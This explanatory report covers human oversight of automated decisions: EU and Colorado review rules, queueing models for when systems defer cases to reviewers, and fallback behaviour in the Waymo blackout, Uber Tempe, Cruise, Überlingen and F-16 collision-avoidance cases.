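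Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

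An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Colorado has gone further in specifying what a review involves. The state's Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026 under its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules become final 20 days after publication. Enforcement may take longer because the company xAI has challenged the Act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the Attorney General cannot enforce it until 14 days after a federal court rules on xAI's motion.

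The Act covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance when an automated tool materially influences them. A decision stays in scope even if a human reviews it (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026), so the Act removes the incentive to add a nominal reviewer. It would cover the bank's loan decisions but probably not its fraud check, because Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists fraud prevention among the exclusions.

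*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes adopted rules on tools that score or rank job applicants. If the employer reviews a tool's result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the tool influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. These conditions are close to those that the research supports.

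Decisions that go against a tool's output are more doubtful evidence of independent review. Staney notes that an employer can point to such a decision, and the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) similarly treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. An override shows that the reviewer was able to disagree. But most of the bail judges also disagreed with their algorithm, and their overrides were no better than random. An employer could also reject a few of the tool's top candidates arbitrarily to look independent.

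People who receive an adverse decision can ask for a human review, so this is a form of appeal, not deferral. The organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and AI may not assist in the review. The ban prevents a second machine opinion from swaying the reviewer, but it also rules out tools that might help find a mistake in a long file.

Under the August draft, the reviewer would, whenever feasible, be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Reviewers would need training in the subject, freedom from pressure by senior management and protection against retaliation. They would have to justify their decision in writing whether they approved, changed or overrode the output, so approving it would not have been the easier option. The department revised the draft in October, before adopting the final rules.

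In one of the draft's examples, a landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease because the software counted violations she had been cleared of. The reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence, because the software never had that information and checking that it worked correctly would not reveal the mistake. In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card because of a low credit score, and the reviewer need only confirm that the software functioned as expected. That check would catch a malfunction but not a badly chosen threshold, which is the kind of error that comes from a wrong objective.

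The right to review applies only where review is commercially reasonable. The adopted rules require weighing the potential harm to the consumer against factors such as the cost of review and the availability of qualified people, and a company that refuses review must support its refusal with specific evidence. This test resembles the expected-cost rule for deferral, except that the harm considered is to the consumer rather than the company.

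### Does requiring human oversight do more harm than good?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that such requirements can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and compared what they expect of human overseers with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the role, because they defer to wrong advice, override good advice and often add their own biases.

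If so, an oversight requirement gives false reassurance. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for a decision that the agency and the software's developer largely shaped. The same could happen in Austin if the inquiry considered only the agent who typed "No", and not what the agent could see or why one answer was enough to move the car.

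Green proposes to shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review and approve the plan.

One reply to Green is that bad results come from bad arrangements, which organisations can change. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. The Allegheny screeners seem to have had most of these, and they were more likely to override the tool when it was wrong. Employers can also test their reviewers. Airport security, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. A bank could add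 old payments with known outcomes to its analysts' queue, and Waymo could send its agents recorded scenes of buses with their signals on and off.

The reply addresses the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it does not address much of Green's argument, because he also wants evidence before deployment. None of the three laws sets a minimum accuracy for reviewers. Colorado's August draft would have required organisations to record who reviewed a case, when, with what evidence and with what result. Those records would let people check how reviewers work, but someone would still have to find out which decisions were right.

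Good review also takes time to build. AFSA (2026), a trade body for lenders, told the Colorado Department of Law that a review function with qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and documentation could not responsibly be created within weeks. It asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement after the final rules. Lenders have an interest in delay, but the estimate is plausible. It suggests that a company that adds human review shortly before a deadline will probably get review in name only.

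## Review queues and the cost of waiting

Even good reviewers give late answers when too many cases reach them. The rule behind the 9% threshold does not account for this delay, because it uses a fixed cost of 5 per review whether the analyst is idle or already has twenty payments waiting.

### One reviewer and a line of cases

Suppose a single analyst reviews the payments the bank holds. A review takes her six minutes on average, so she can finish ten an hour. If a payment came exactly every seven and a half minutes and every review took exactly six, no payment would wait. In practice, payments come in bunches and some reviews take much longer than others, so payments sometimes have to wait.

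The simplest model of a review queue, the M/M/1 queue, treats both the arrival of payments and the time an analyst takes to review them as random. A new payment is equally likely to arrive at any moment, however recently the last one came. While the analyst is working on a case, she is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long she has already spent on it.

Let a be the average number of arrivals per hour, and assume it is below 10. Over a long period, the number of cases with the analyst rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. The hourly rate of rises is a times the share of time with n cases, and the hourly rate of falls is 10 times the share of time with n + 1 cases. So the share of time with n + 1 cases is a/10 of the share with n. At 8 arrivals an hour, she has no cases 20% of the time, one case 16% of the time, two cases 12.8%, and so on. The average number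 of cases, including the one under review, is a / (10 − a), which here is 4.

By Little's law, that average also equals the arrival rate times the average time a case stays, so the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (10 − a) hours. If the analyst takes payments in order of arrival, the chance that a decision comes more than t hours after arrival is e^(−(10 − a)t). The last column of the table applies this formula to a 30-minute deadline (t = 0.5).

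| Arrivals per hour | Average number of cases with the analyst | Average time to a decision | Share later than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 8 | 4 | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 hour | 61% |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 hours | 78% |

Above 10 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows without limit. At 12 an hour, it grows by about 16 cases over an eight-hour shift.

The analyst is idle for a fifth of the time when she receives 8 payments an hour. If a manager sends her 9.5 an hour to reduce that idle time, the average payment takes four times as long to get through review.

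Larger teams have shorter waits at the same workload per person. If ten such analysts share one queue that receives 80 payments an hour, the average wait before a review starts is about one minute, compared with 24 minutes for the lone analyst, because a payment waits only when all ten are busy. Their backlog still grows without limit if more than 100 payments arrive an hour.

### The price of one more review

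Suppose each hour that a payment spends with the analyst costs 4. The total delay cost per hour is then 4a / (10 − a), which is 16 at 8 arrivals an hour and 76 at 9.5. The slope of this formula gives the marginal congestion cost, the extra delay cost per additional case:

4 × 10 / (10 − a)².

Each additional payment sent for review adds 10 to total delay costs at 8 arrivals an hour and 160 at 9.5. Most of this comes from delaying other payments. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the additional payment spends two hours in the system, which costs 8, and adds 152 to the delay costs of the others. A rule that counted only the payment's own expected wait would therefore still send too many payments for review.

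In the earlier example, an error costs 100, a review costs 5 and the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes is 4. At 8 arrivals an hour, congestion raises the total cost of a review from 9 to 19, so the deferral threshold rises from 9% to 19%. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the total cost is 169, which is more than the cost of a certain error, so no case is worth deferring. If there are only two possible answers, deferral stops being worthwhile at just over 9 arrivals an hour, because the better guess never has more than a 50% chance of being wrong.

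The threshold also affects how many payments the analyst receives. A threshold of 19% is right only if payments above it arrive at 8 an hour. Suppose they do, and that the old threshold of 9% sent her 9.5 an hour. The 1.5 payments an hour that she no longer sees each have a 9% to 19% chance of error, so reviewing them would have saved at most 10 each, or 15 an hour. Leaving them to the software saves 60 an hour in delay costs.

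Research on deferral usually treats the price of a review as fixed. Singh and colleagues derive a break-even price for each of their datasets, below which deferral saves money. But the price of a review depends on how many cases the system defers. If a more cautious rule raised the lone analyst's load from 3 reviews an hour to 9, the marginal congestion cost would rise from less than 1 to 40. The bank would need to compare the break-even price with the cost of a review at the higher volume.

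### Moving the threshold with the backlog

The congestion cost of 10 is an average over quiet and busy periods. A system with access to the current backlog can estimate this cost more precisely for each case.

Suppose 8 payments arrive per hour and a new one finds n others with the analyst. The order of service doesn't change the total delay cost, so we can assume the new payment goes last, behind even later arrivals. It then leaves only when the analyst has cleared the whole line. On average, 10 cases leave and 8 arrive each hour, so the line shortens by two cases an hour and a line of n + 1 cases takes (n + 1)/2 hours to clear. At a delay cost of 4 per hour, the new payment adds 2(n + 1) to the total.

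| Cases already with the analyst | Delay cost of adding one more | Deferral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 10 | 19% |
| 10 | 22 | 31% |
| 20 | 42 | 51% |

These figures hold only if 8 payments an hour keep arriving however long the line is. A moving threshold would send fewer payments to review when the line is long, so the figures for long lines are too high. To find the best policy, the designer has to work out how each decision affects the later ones.

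In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model a team of reviewers working with software whose reliability switches at random between normal and degraded states. They prove that the best threshold for sending a case to review rises with the backlog and falls when the software degrades. Letting the queue grow for a while is worthwhile in a degraded state because each unreviewed case is riskier.

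These two effects conflict when the data change, because degraded software makes more cases worth reviewing and the queue soon grows long. Wang and Rachev prove that beyond a certain combination of arrivals and degradation, no policy can maintain a safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. For example, the bank's standard might require a review of every payment with more than a 20% chance of error. If a change in the data raises the number of such payments from 8 an hour to 12, the lone analyst can't meet the standard, whatever threshold the software uses. The bank has to hire more people, accept fewer payments or relax the standard.

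The model assumes that the system can correctly identify its current state and that reviewers make no mistakes. The first assumption is harder to meet, because classifiers' confidence scores often stay high as their data change.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) mention in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight.

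In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can pass questions to a team of experts. They prove that the best policy defers a question if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the review cost plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one question to the queue. The queue has a maximum length, and when it is full the system must use the model's answer.

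A system can also choose the order of reviews. According to Saketos and colleagues, the content moderation system in Lykouris and Weng (2025) decides which posts to send to reviewers and which of those they see first. Lykouris and Weng compare it with a benchmark that assumes every post sent is reviewed immediately, so part of the gap between the two may come from delay that no policy could avoid. Saketos and colleagues instead compare their system with the best policy subject to the same queue.

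### Questions that can wait

Waiting wastes less time if the system can do something useful in the meantime. Wang and colleagues model several AI agents that work for one person, for example a procurement manager. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept. It can ask her, search past orders for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

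Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, because each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there.

An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking the manager early, since it can work while the question waits. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question and leave the manager free for another agent. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking of questions based on each task alone is always optimal, because the question the manager should answer first depends on what else is waiting.

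The paper's policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Once only the manager can supply the missing information, the policy's cost is provably at most twice the minimum. In simulations of 864 sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the minimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. It also had the lowest average cost in a case study where language-model agents carried out procurement tasks. The model assumes that the manager's answers are always right and that the system has the correct probability that a search will succeed.

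### Learning from the reviewed cases alone

To set a threshold, a system needs data on how often it is right at each level of confidence. In the setting Saketos and colleagues study, these data come only from deferred cases, because nobody checks the answers the system gives by itself.

A system that gets feedback only on the cases it defers can get stuck overestimating its accuracy. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time at some confidence level, and the system defers those cases whenever it estimates that accuracy to be below 80%. It defers the first five, and the model happens to be right on all of them, which has a 17% chance. The system now estimates the accuracy at 100% and stops deferring these cases. It gets no more feedback on them, so the estimate stays at 100% even though 30% of the answers are wrong. An underestimate gets corrected, because the system keeps deferring and each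 review improves the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. In a run of 50,000 questions, five right answers out of five give an estimate of only 7%, and the estimate rises above 80% only after 60 right answers in a row. The system therefore defers more at first, but it still accepts the model's answer when the review queue is too long to justify a review.

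They prove that the extra cost of having to learn the accuracies grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions reduce the average extra cost per question about tenfold. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In simulated queues with real mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the backlog into account made no difference when the experts finished each question before the next arrived, but greatly reduced costs when they were slower. The experts in these simulations were always right, unlike most human reviewers.

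Waiting also delays feedback, because only the review shows whether the model was right. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the lone analyst reaches a verdict two hours after the payment on average. If a change in the data causes both the errors and the backlog, the backlog delays the reviews that would reveal the errors.

### The San Francisco blackout

None of these papers measures delays in a working review team. Some field evidence comes from San Francisco, where a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

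Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it can proceed, and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission about a day when traffic lights began failing at about noon. It reported that its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or sending them back to depots.

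Residents saw groups of up to five Waymos stopped at street corners (Mission Local, 2025). At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

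Emergency services also had to wait on the phone line that Waymo runs for them. The city needed this line most when delays in the review queue had already left cars in the road. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the head of the emergency department, quoted in The Voice of San Francisco.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted under the regulator's definition as needing outside help. Some accounts, including SFCTA's, mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo says the total includes stops for heavy traffic and other ordinary causes, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an agent.

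In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and Waymo's staff, tow trucks or emergency workers moved the other cars. So in many cases, the wait for an agent may only have delayed the car's crossing of the intersection.

### Waymo's explanation and its critics

At first, Waymo did not explain why its cars had stood still for so long. Experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote agents, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Three days after the blackout, Waymo gave a different explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and said it was now adapting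 them to the fleet's current size.

This suggests that a threshold can become wrong even if neither the software nor the agents get worse. A request from one of a hundred cars delays few others, but the same request from one of several thousand can delay many if the number of agents hasn't grown as fast as the fleet.

The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence that the requests were unnecessary, because Waymo does not separate the signals that cars crossed on their own from those where an agent helped. Success at the first kind would be little evidence that the cars could have managed the second alone, since they presumably requested help where they were least certain.

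Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also blamed poor preparation, since power cuts are common in California. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

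In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests, in what he calls speculation, that Waymo may have managed its queue of requests badly. He says he has seen companies in this industry with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than their agents can handle. Some of the stalled Waymos also blocked others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first. If he is right, the simple queue formula understates the problem, because a waiting car can cause other cars to send requests.

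At a city hearing in March 2026, supervisors asked whether agents in the Philippines could assess conditions in San Francisco. Waymo's managers replied that the agents' location had not contributed to the delays and that the company could add agents as demand rose, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). But on 20 December, any increase was too small or too late to prevent the backlog.

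### Why average capacity is misleading

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That could be plenty on a normal day, but outsiders can't check because none of the seven companies in the senator's inquiry disclosed how often their cars need help. Even an average would not show whether Waymo had enough agents for a blackout.

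Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of sending a request in any minute, so they send 8 a minute on average. If the requests are independent, the total exceeds 20 in fewer than one minute out of 10,000, so a team that can answer 20 a minute will almost always keep up. But a blackout can make the requests correlated by raising every car's chance at once. If the chance rises to 10%, the cars send an average of 80 a minute until the blackout ends.

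The same thing can happen at a bank. Suppose the lone analyst works at a desk staffed day and night, which can review 10 payments an hour and receives 120 a day, an average of 5 an hour. The desk uses half its capacity, and with random arrivals a decision takes 12 minutes on average, including the wait. Now suppose the daily total is the same, but 72 of the 120 payments arrive within one hour, perhaps because a large shop has changed its payment system, while the other 48 arrive at a steady 2 an hour. At the end of that hour 64 payments are waiting, and the desk needs another eight hours to clear them.

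The delay cost also grows faster than the backlog, because each case waits for all those ahead of it. If each case-hour of delay costs 4 and no new cases arrive, the analyst clears a backlog of 10 cases at a delay cost of 22 and a backlog of 100 at a delay cost of 2,020. A company that notices a surge early can therefore save a lot, even if it can't stop the surge.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

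The regional marking takes advantage of the requests' common cause. If hundreds of cars send in much the same question, one answer can settle much of their uncertainty and free the agents to help cars with other problems. But a mistake also affects every car in the region. A busy junction where police are directing traffic, for instance, may still need a separate answer.

Waymo also told the city that it had trained more staff for its emergency phone line, introduced a system for prioritising problems and made it easier to add staff during major incidents. It would not say how many extra people it had hired. Since July 2026, California law has required such companies to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. That requirement does not limit how long a car can wait for an agent.

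Waymos stalled in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when one disabled car held up a row of others behind it. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" (SFist, *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*, 2026), so the incident is not a clear test of the changes to remote assistance. The mayor then asked the state to require proof that driverless fleets can handle large-scale incidents (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

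In August, the Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company plans to expand gradually. Hiring agents in proportion to the number of cars would not be enough to prevent another backlog. If a blackout multiplies every car's requests by ten, twice as many agents serving twice as many cars would be just as overloaded.

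## What the system does when no answer comes in time

Some requests will still be unanswered when a decision is due, however many reviewers an organisation hires. The system's fallback action then determines the outcome. Most fallbacks are one of five kinds, which the table shows for a fraud check awaiting an answer about a fuel purchase and a driverless taxi awaiting an answer about a junction.

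| Fallback | Fuel purchase | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keep the payment pending | Wait at the stop line |
| Stop | Freeze the card | Pull over and end the trip |
| Refuse | Decline the payment | Take another route |
| Proceed | Approve the payment | Cross on the software's own judgment |
| Take a partial step | Approve the first 30 only | Creep forward for a better view |

### Safe states

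A system has a safe state if a case can wait there without much further harm. A bank can hold a transfer that is due next week, and a factory robot can usually cut power to its motors. An airliner can't stop in flight, but it can circle while the crew works on a fault, though only until fuel runs low. Circling won't prevent a collision with another aircraft thirty seconds away.

Whether a state is safe depends on the situation as well as the machine. A stationary car is safe in a parking bay but much less safe in a traffic lane, as the San Francisco blackout showed. When an automated car can't continue, it should reach a stopped condition that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard, because without one a car that just pauses in an active lane might qualify. He thinks a system that pauses there while it waits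 for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

### Comparing the time needed with the time left

A simple test is to compare the time a person needs to notice the request, understand the situation, decide and act with the time left before the harm becomes unavoidable. That point can come well before the harm itself. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second, 40 metres from a wall, will hit it in two seconds unless it brakes. If the car needs 30 metres to stop, only half a second remains for a decision.

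If a person always needs longer than that, a request can't improve the outcome and only the fallback matters. More often, people answer in time in some cases and not in others. If p is the chance of an answer in time, the expected cost of deferring is

cost of asking + p × loss with the person's answer + (1 − p) × loss with the fallback.

Suppose, as before, that an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 5. The machine errs on 20% of cases like this one, so its expected loss if it decides immediately is 20. The reviewer errs on 4%. If the system refuses when no answer comes in time, and refusing would be wrong 60% of the time, the expected loss from deferring is 5 + 4p + 60(1 − p), where p is the probability that the reviewer answers in time. That is below 20 only if p is more than 80%.

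If the fallback is the machine's best guess, the last term becomes 20(1 − p), and deferring is worthwhile once p exceeds 31%. This assumes that the guess is still as good at the deadline and that waiting does no harm. So a bank with slow reviewers may gain more from a better fallback than from faster reviews.

### Takeover requests in cars

Car makers have had to quantify both durations. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's input, at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The rules have been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record.

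When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must step up the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which stops the car with the hazard lights on. This manoeuvre must not begin until ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. It does not set a single lead time. At a steady 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, takes another 160 metres and nine seconds. The demand must therefore come at least 520 metres, or 19 seconds, before the exit.

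For an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the system asks the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, and the driver gets ten seconds to respond only if that much time is available. If braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision, the system must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

Ten seconds may not be enough time for a driver to take over from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer when they had a device in their hands, and about 1.4 seconds longer when the warning was only visual than when they could hear or feel it. They were a second faster on their second takeover, which suggests that real drivers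 who rarely get a request may be slower than practised volunteers.

Drivers also took over more slowly when they had more time, averaging 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. A long takeover time in a calm test therefore doesn't prove that the same driver would be too slow in an emergency.

The study most often cited for long takeover times, Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), tested 26 drivers in a simulator with no time pressure, while they either watched the system or read a newspaper. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

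The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advised designers to plan for the whole range of takeover times, not just the average. Zhang and colleagues' data support this advice, because conditions with a longer average also had a much wider spread. A designer who relies on the average will therefore underestimate the slowest drivers' takeover times most when drivers are distracted. With the regulation's ten seconds, the slowest driver in the newspaper study would still have been reading when the car began to stop. Stopping on a motorway is an unpleasant fallback, but it is far better than letting the car continue with nobody driving.

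Takeover time is also an incomplete measure of how long people need, because it ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds without yet knowing why. In an earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, longer time budgets led to slower but better takeovers, and anything under seven seconds was considered too short for a fully distracted driver. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, where drivers face no physical danger.

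The regulation also tries to shorten the time needed. The system must check continuously that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement, and warn the driver as soon as it can't confirm this. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system must issue a transition demand. When it issues a demand, it must also switch off any film on the car's own screen, but it can't remove other distractions, such as a newspaper.

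### The one-second delay in Tempe

An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, relied on a person as its fallback, but that person wasn't watching when the car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road on the night of 18 March 2018. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

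The software then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator in the driving seat took over first. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash.

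The alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. The shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data is more than three times as long. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone might not have saved her, because the fallback that followed it was also weak. If the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking would not prevent a collision, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to make the crash less severe. It also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph even if it had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard, after 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold, a rough calculation suggests it would have hit her at about 20 mph, a speed pedestrians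 are much more likely to survive.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for shadows can get hit from behind. But the design relied mainly on the operator for protection in the situations where a person had the least time to react. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked whether operators were paying attention. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and let the system brake as hard as permitted to make a crash less severe.

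### The pull-over in San Francisco

In Tempe the software waited when it should have acted. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco made the opposite mistake on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and, according to the investigation report filed by Cruise (2024), dragged her about 20 feet.

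This second movement was the fallback. Cruise had programmed its cars to reach the minimal risk condition after a collision by getting out of traffic. An engineering firm's analysis, described in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, found that the car moved because it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her and was wrong about its own position. It treated the crash as a side impact, after which clearing the lane would normally make sense.

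According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then set off again one-twentieth of a second later and reached 7.7 mph. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and saw that the car was already pulling over. It came to its final stop at 8.8 seconds because its software had detected a wheel slipping, not because it had recognised a person. If it had not detected the slip, the car might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet.

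Under the timing test, waiting was the right choice because help was seconds away and the car was already stationary. The woman needed rescuing quickly, but moving the car was not going to help her. When firefighters and police arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after any detected collision, even if it holds up traffic. He says the car should at least know where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. He suspects that Cruise's choice was partly a response to public criticism of earlier incidents in which its cars had blocked streets. If so, the company fixed one fallback by making another more dangerous. The designers overlooked the possibility of a person trapped under a car because it was rare, unlike the common and visible problem of blocked lanes.

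UN Regulation 157 has a more cautious rule, though it applies to motorways. Once a minimum risk manoeuvre has stopped a car, the car may not move again without input from a person.

### When the machine's instruction should prevail

A person who answers in time can still make things worse if the answer conflicts with an automatic action already under way. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

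The German accident investigation bureau described the sequence in its 2004 report. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his main telephone lines and part of his collision warning system were out of service for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his order, so both aircraft descended.

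The controller's display did not show the TCAS instructions, so he could not see that his order contradicted one. If the Boeing had stayed level, his order would probably have taken the Tupolev about 1,000 feet below it. The collision happened because each crew obeyed a different source. The investigators found that the international rules on which source should take priority were incomplete and partly contradictory.

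Since the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in 2003, pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. In the last seconds before a possible collision, TCAS has more current data on the two aircraft than the controller does, and its instructions only work if both crews follow them. The controller keeps authority before then, when there is time to look at the wider traffic.

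Since 2014, US F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system that acts without waiting for the pilot to decide. Pilots who fly into the ground are often disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the force of a turn, so they may not respond to a warning. The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

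In 2016 the magazine *Aviation Week* published cockpit footage of a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover while the aircraft dived at supersonic speed. The system pulled it out of the dive. The US Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

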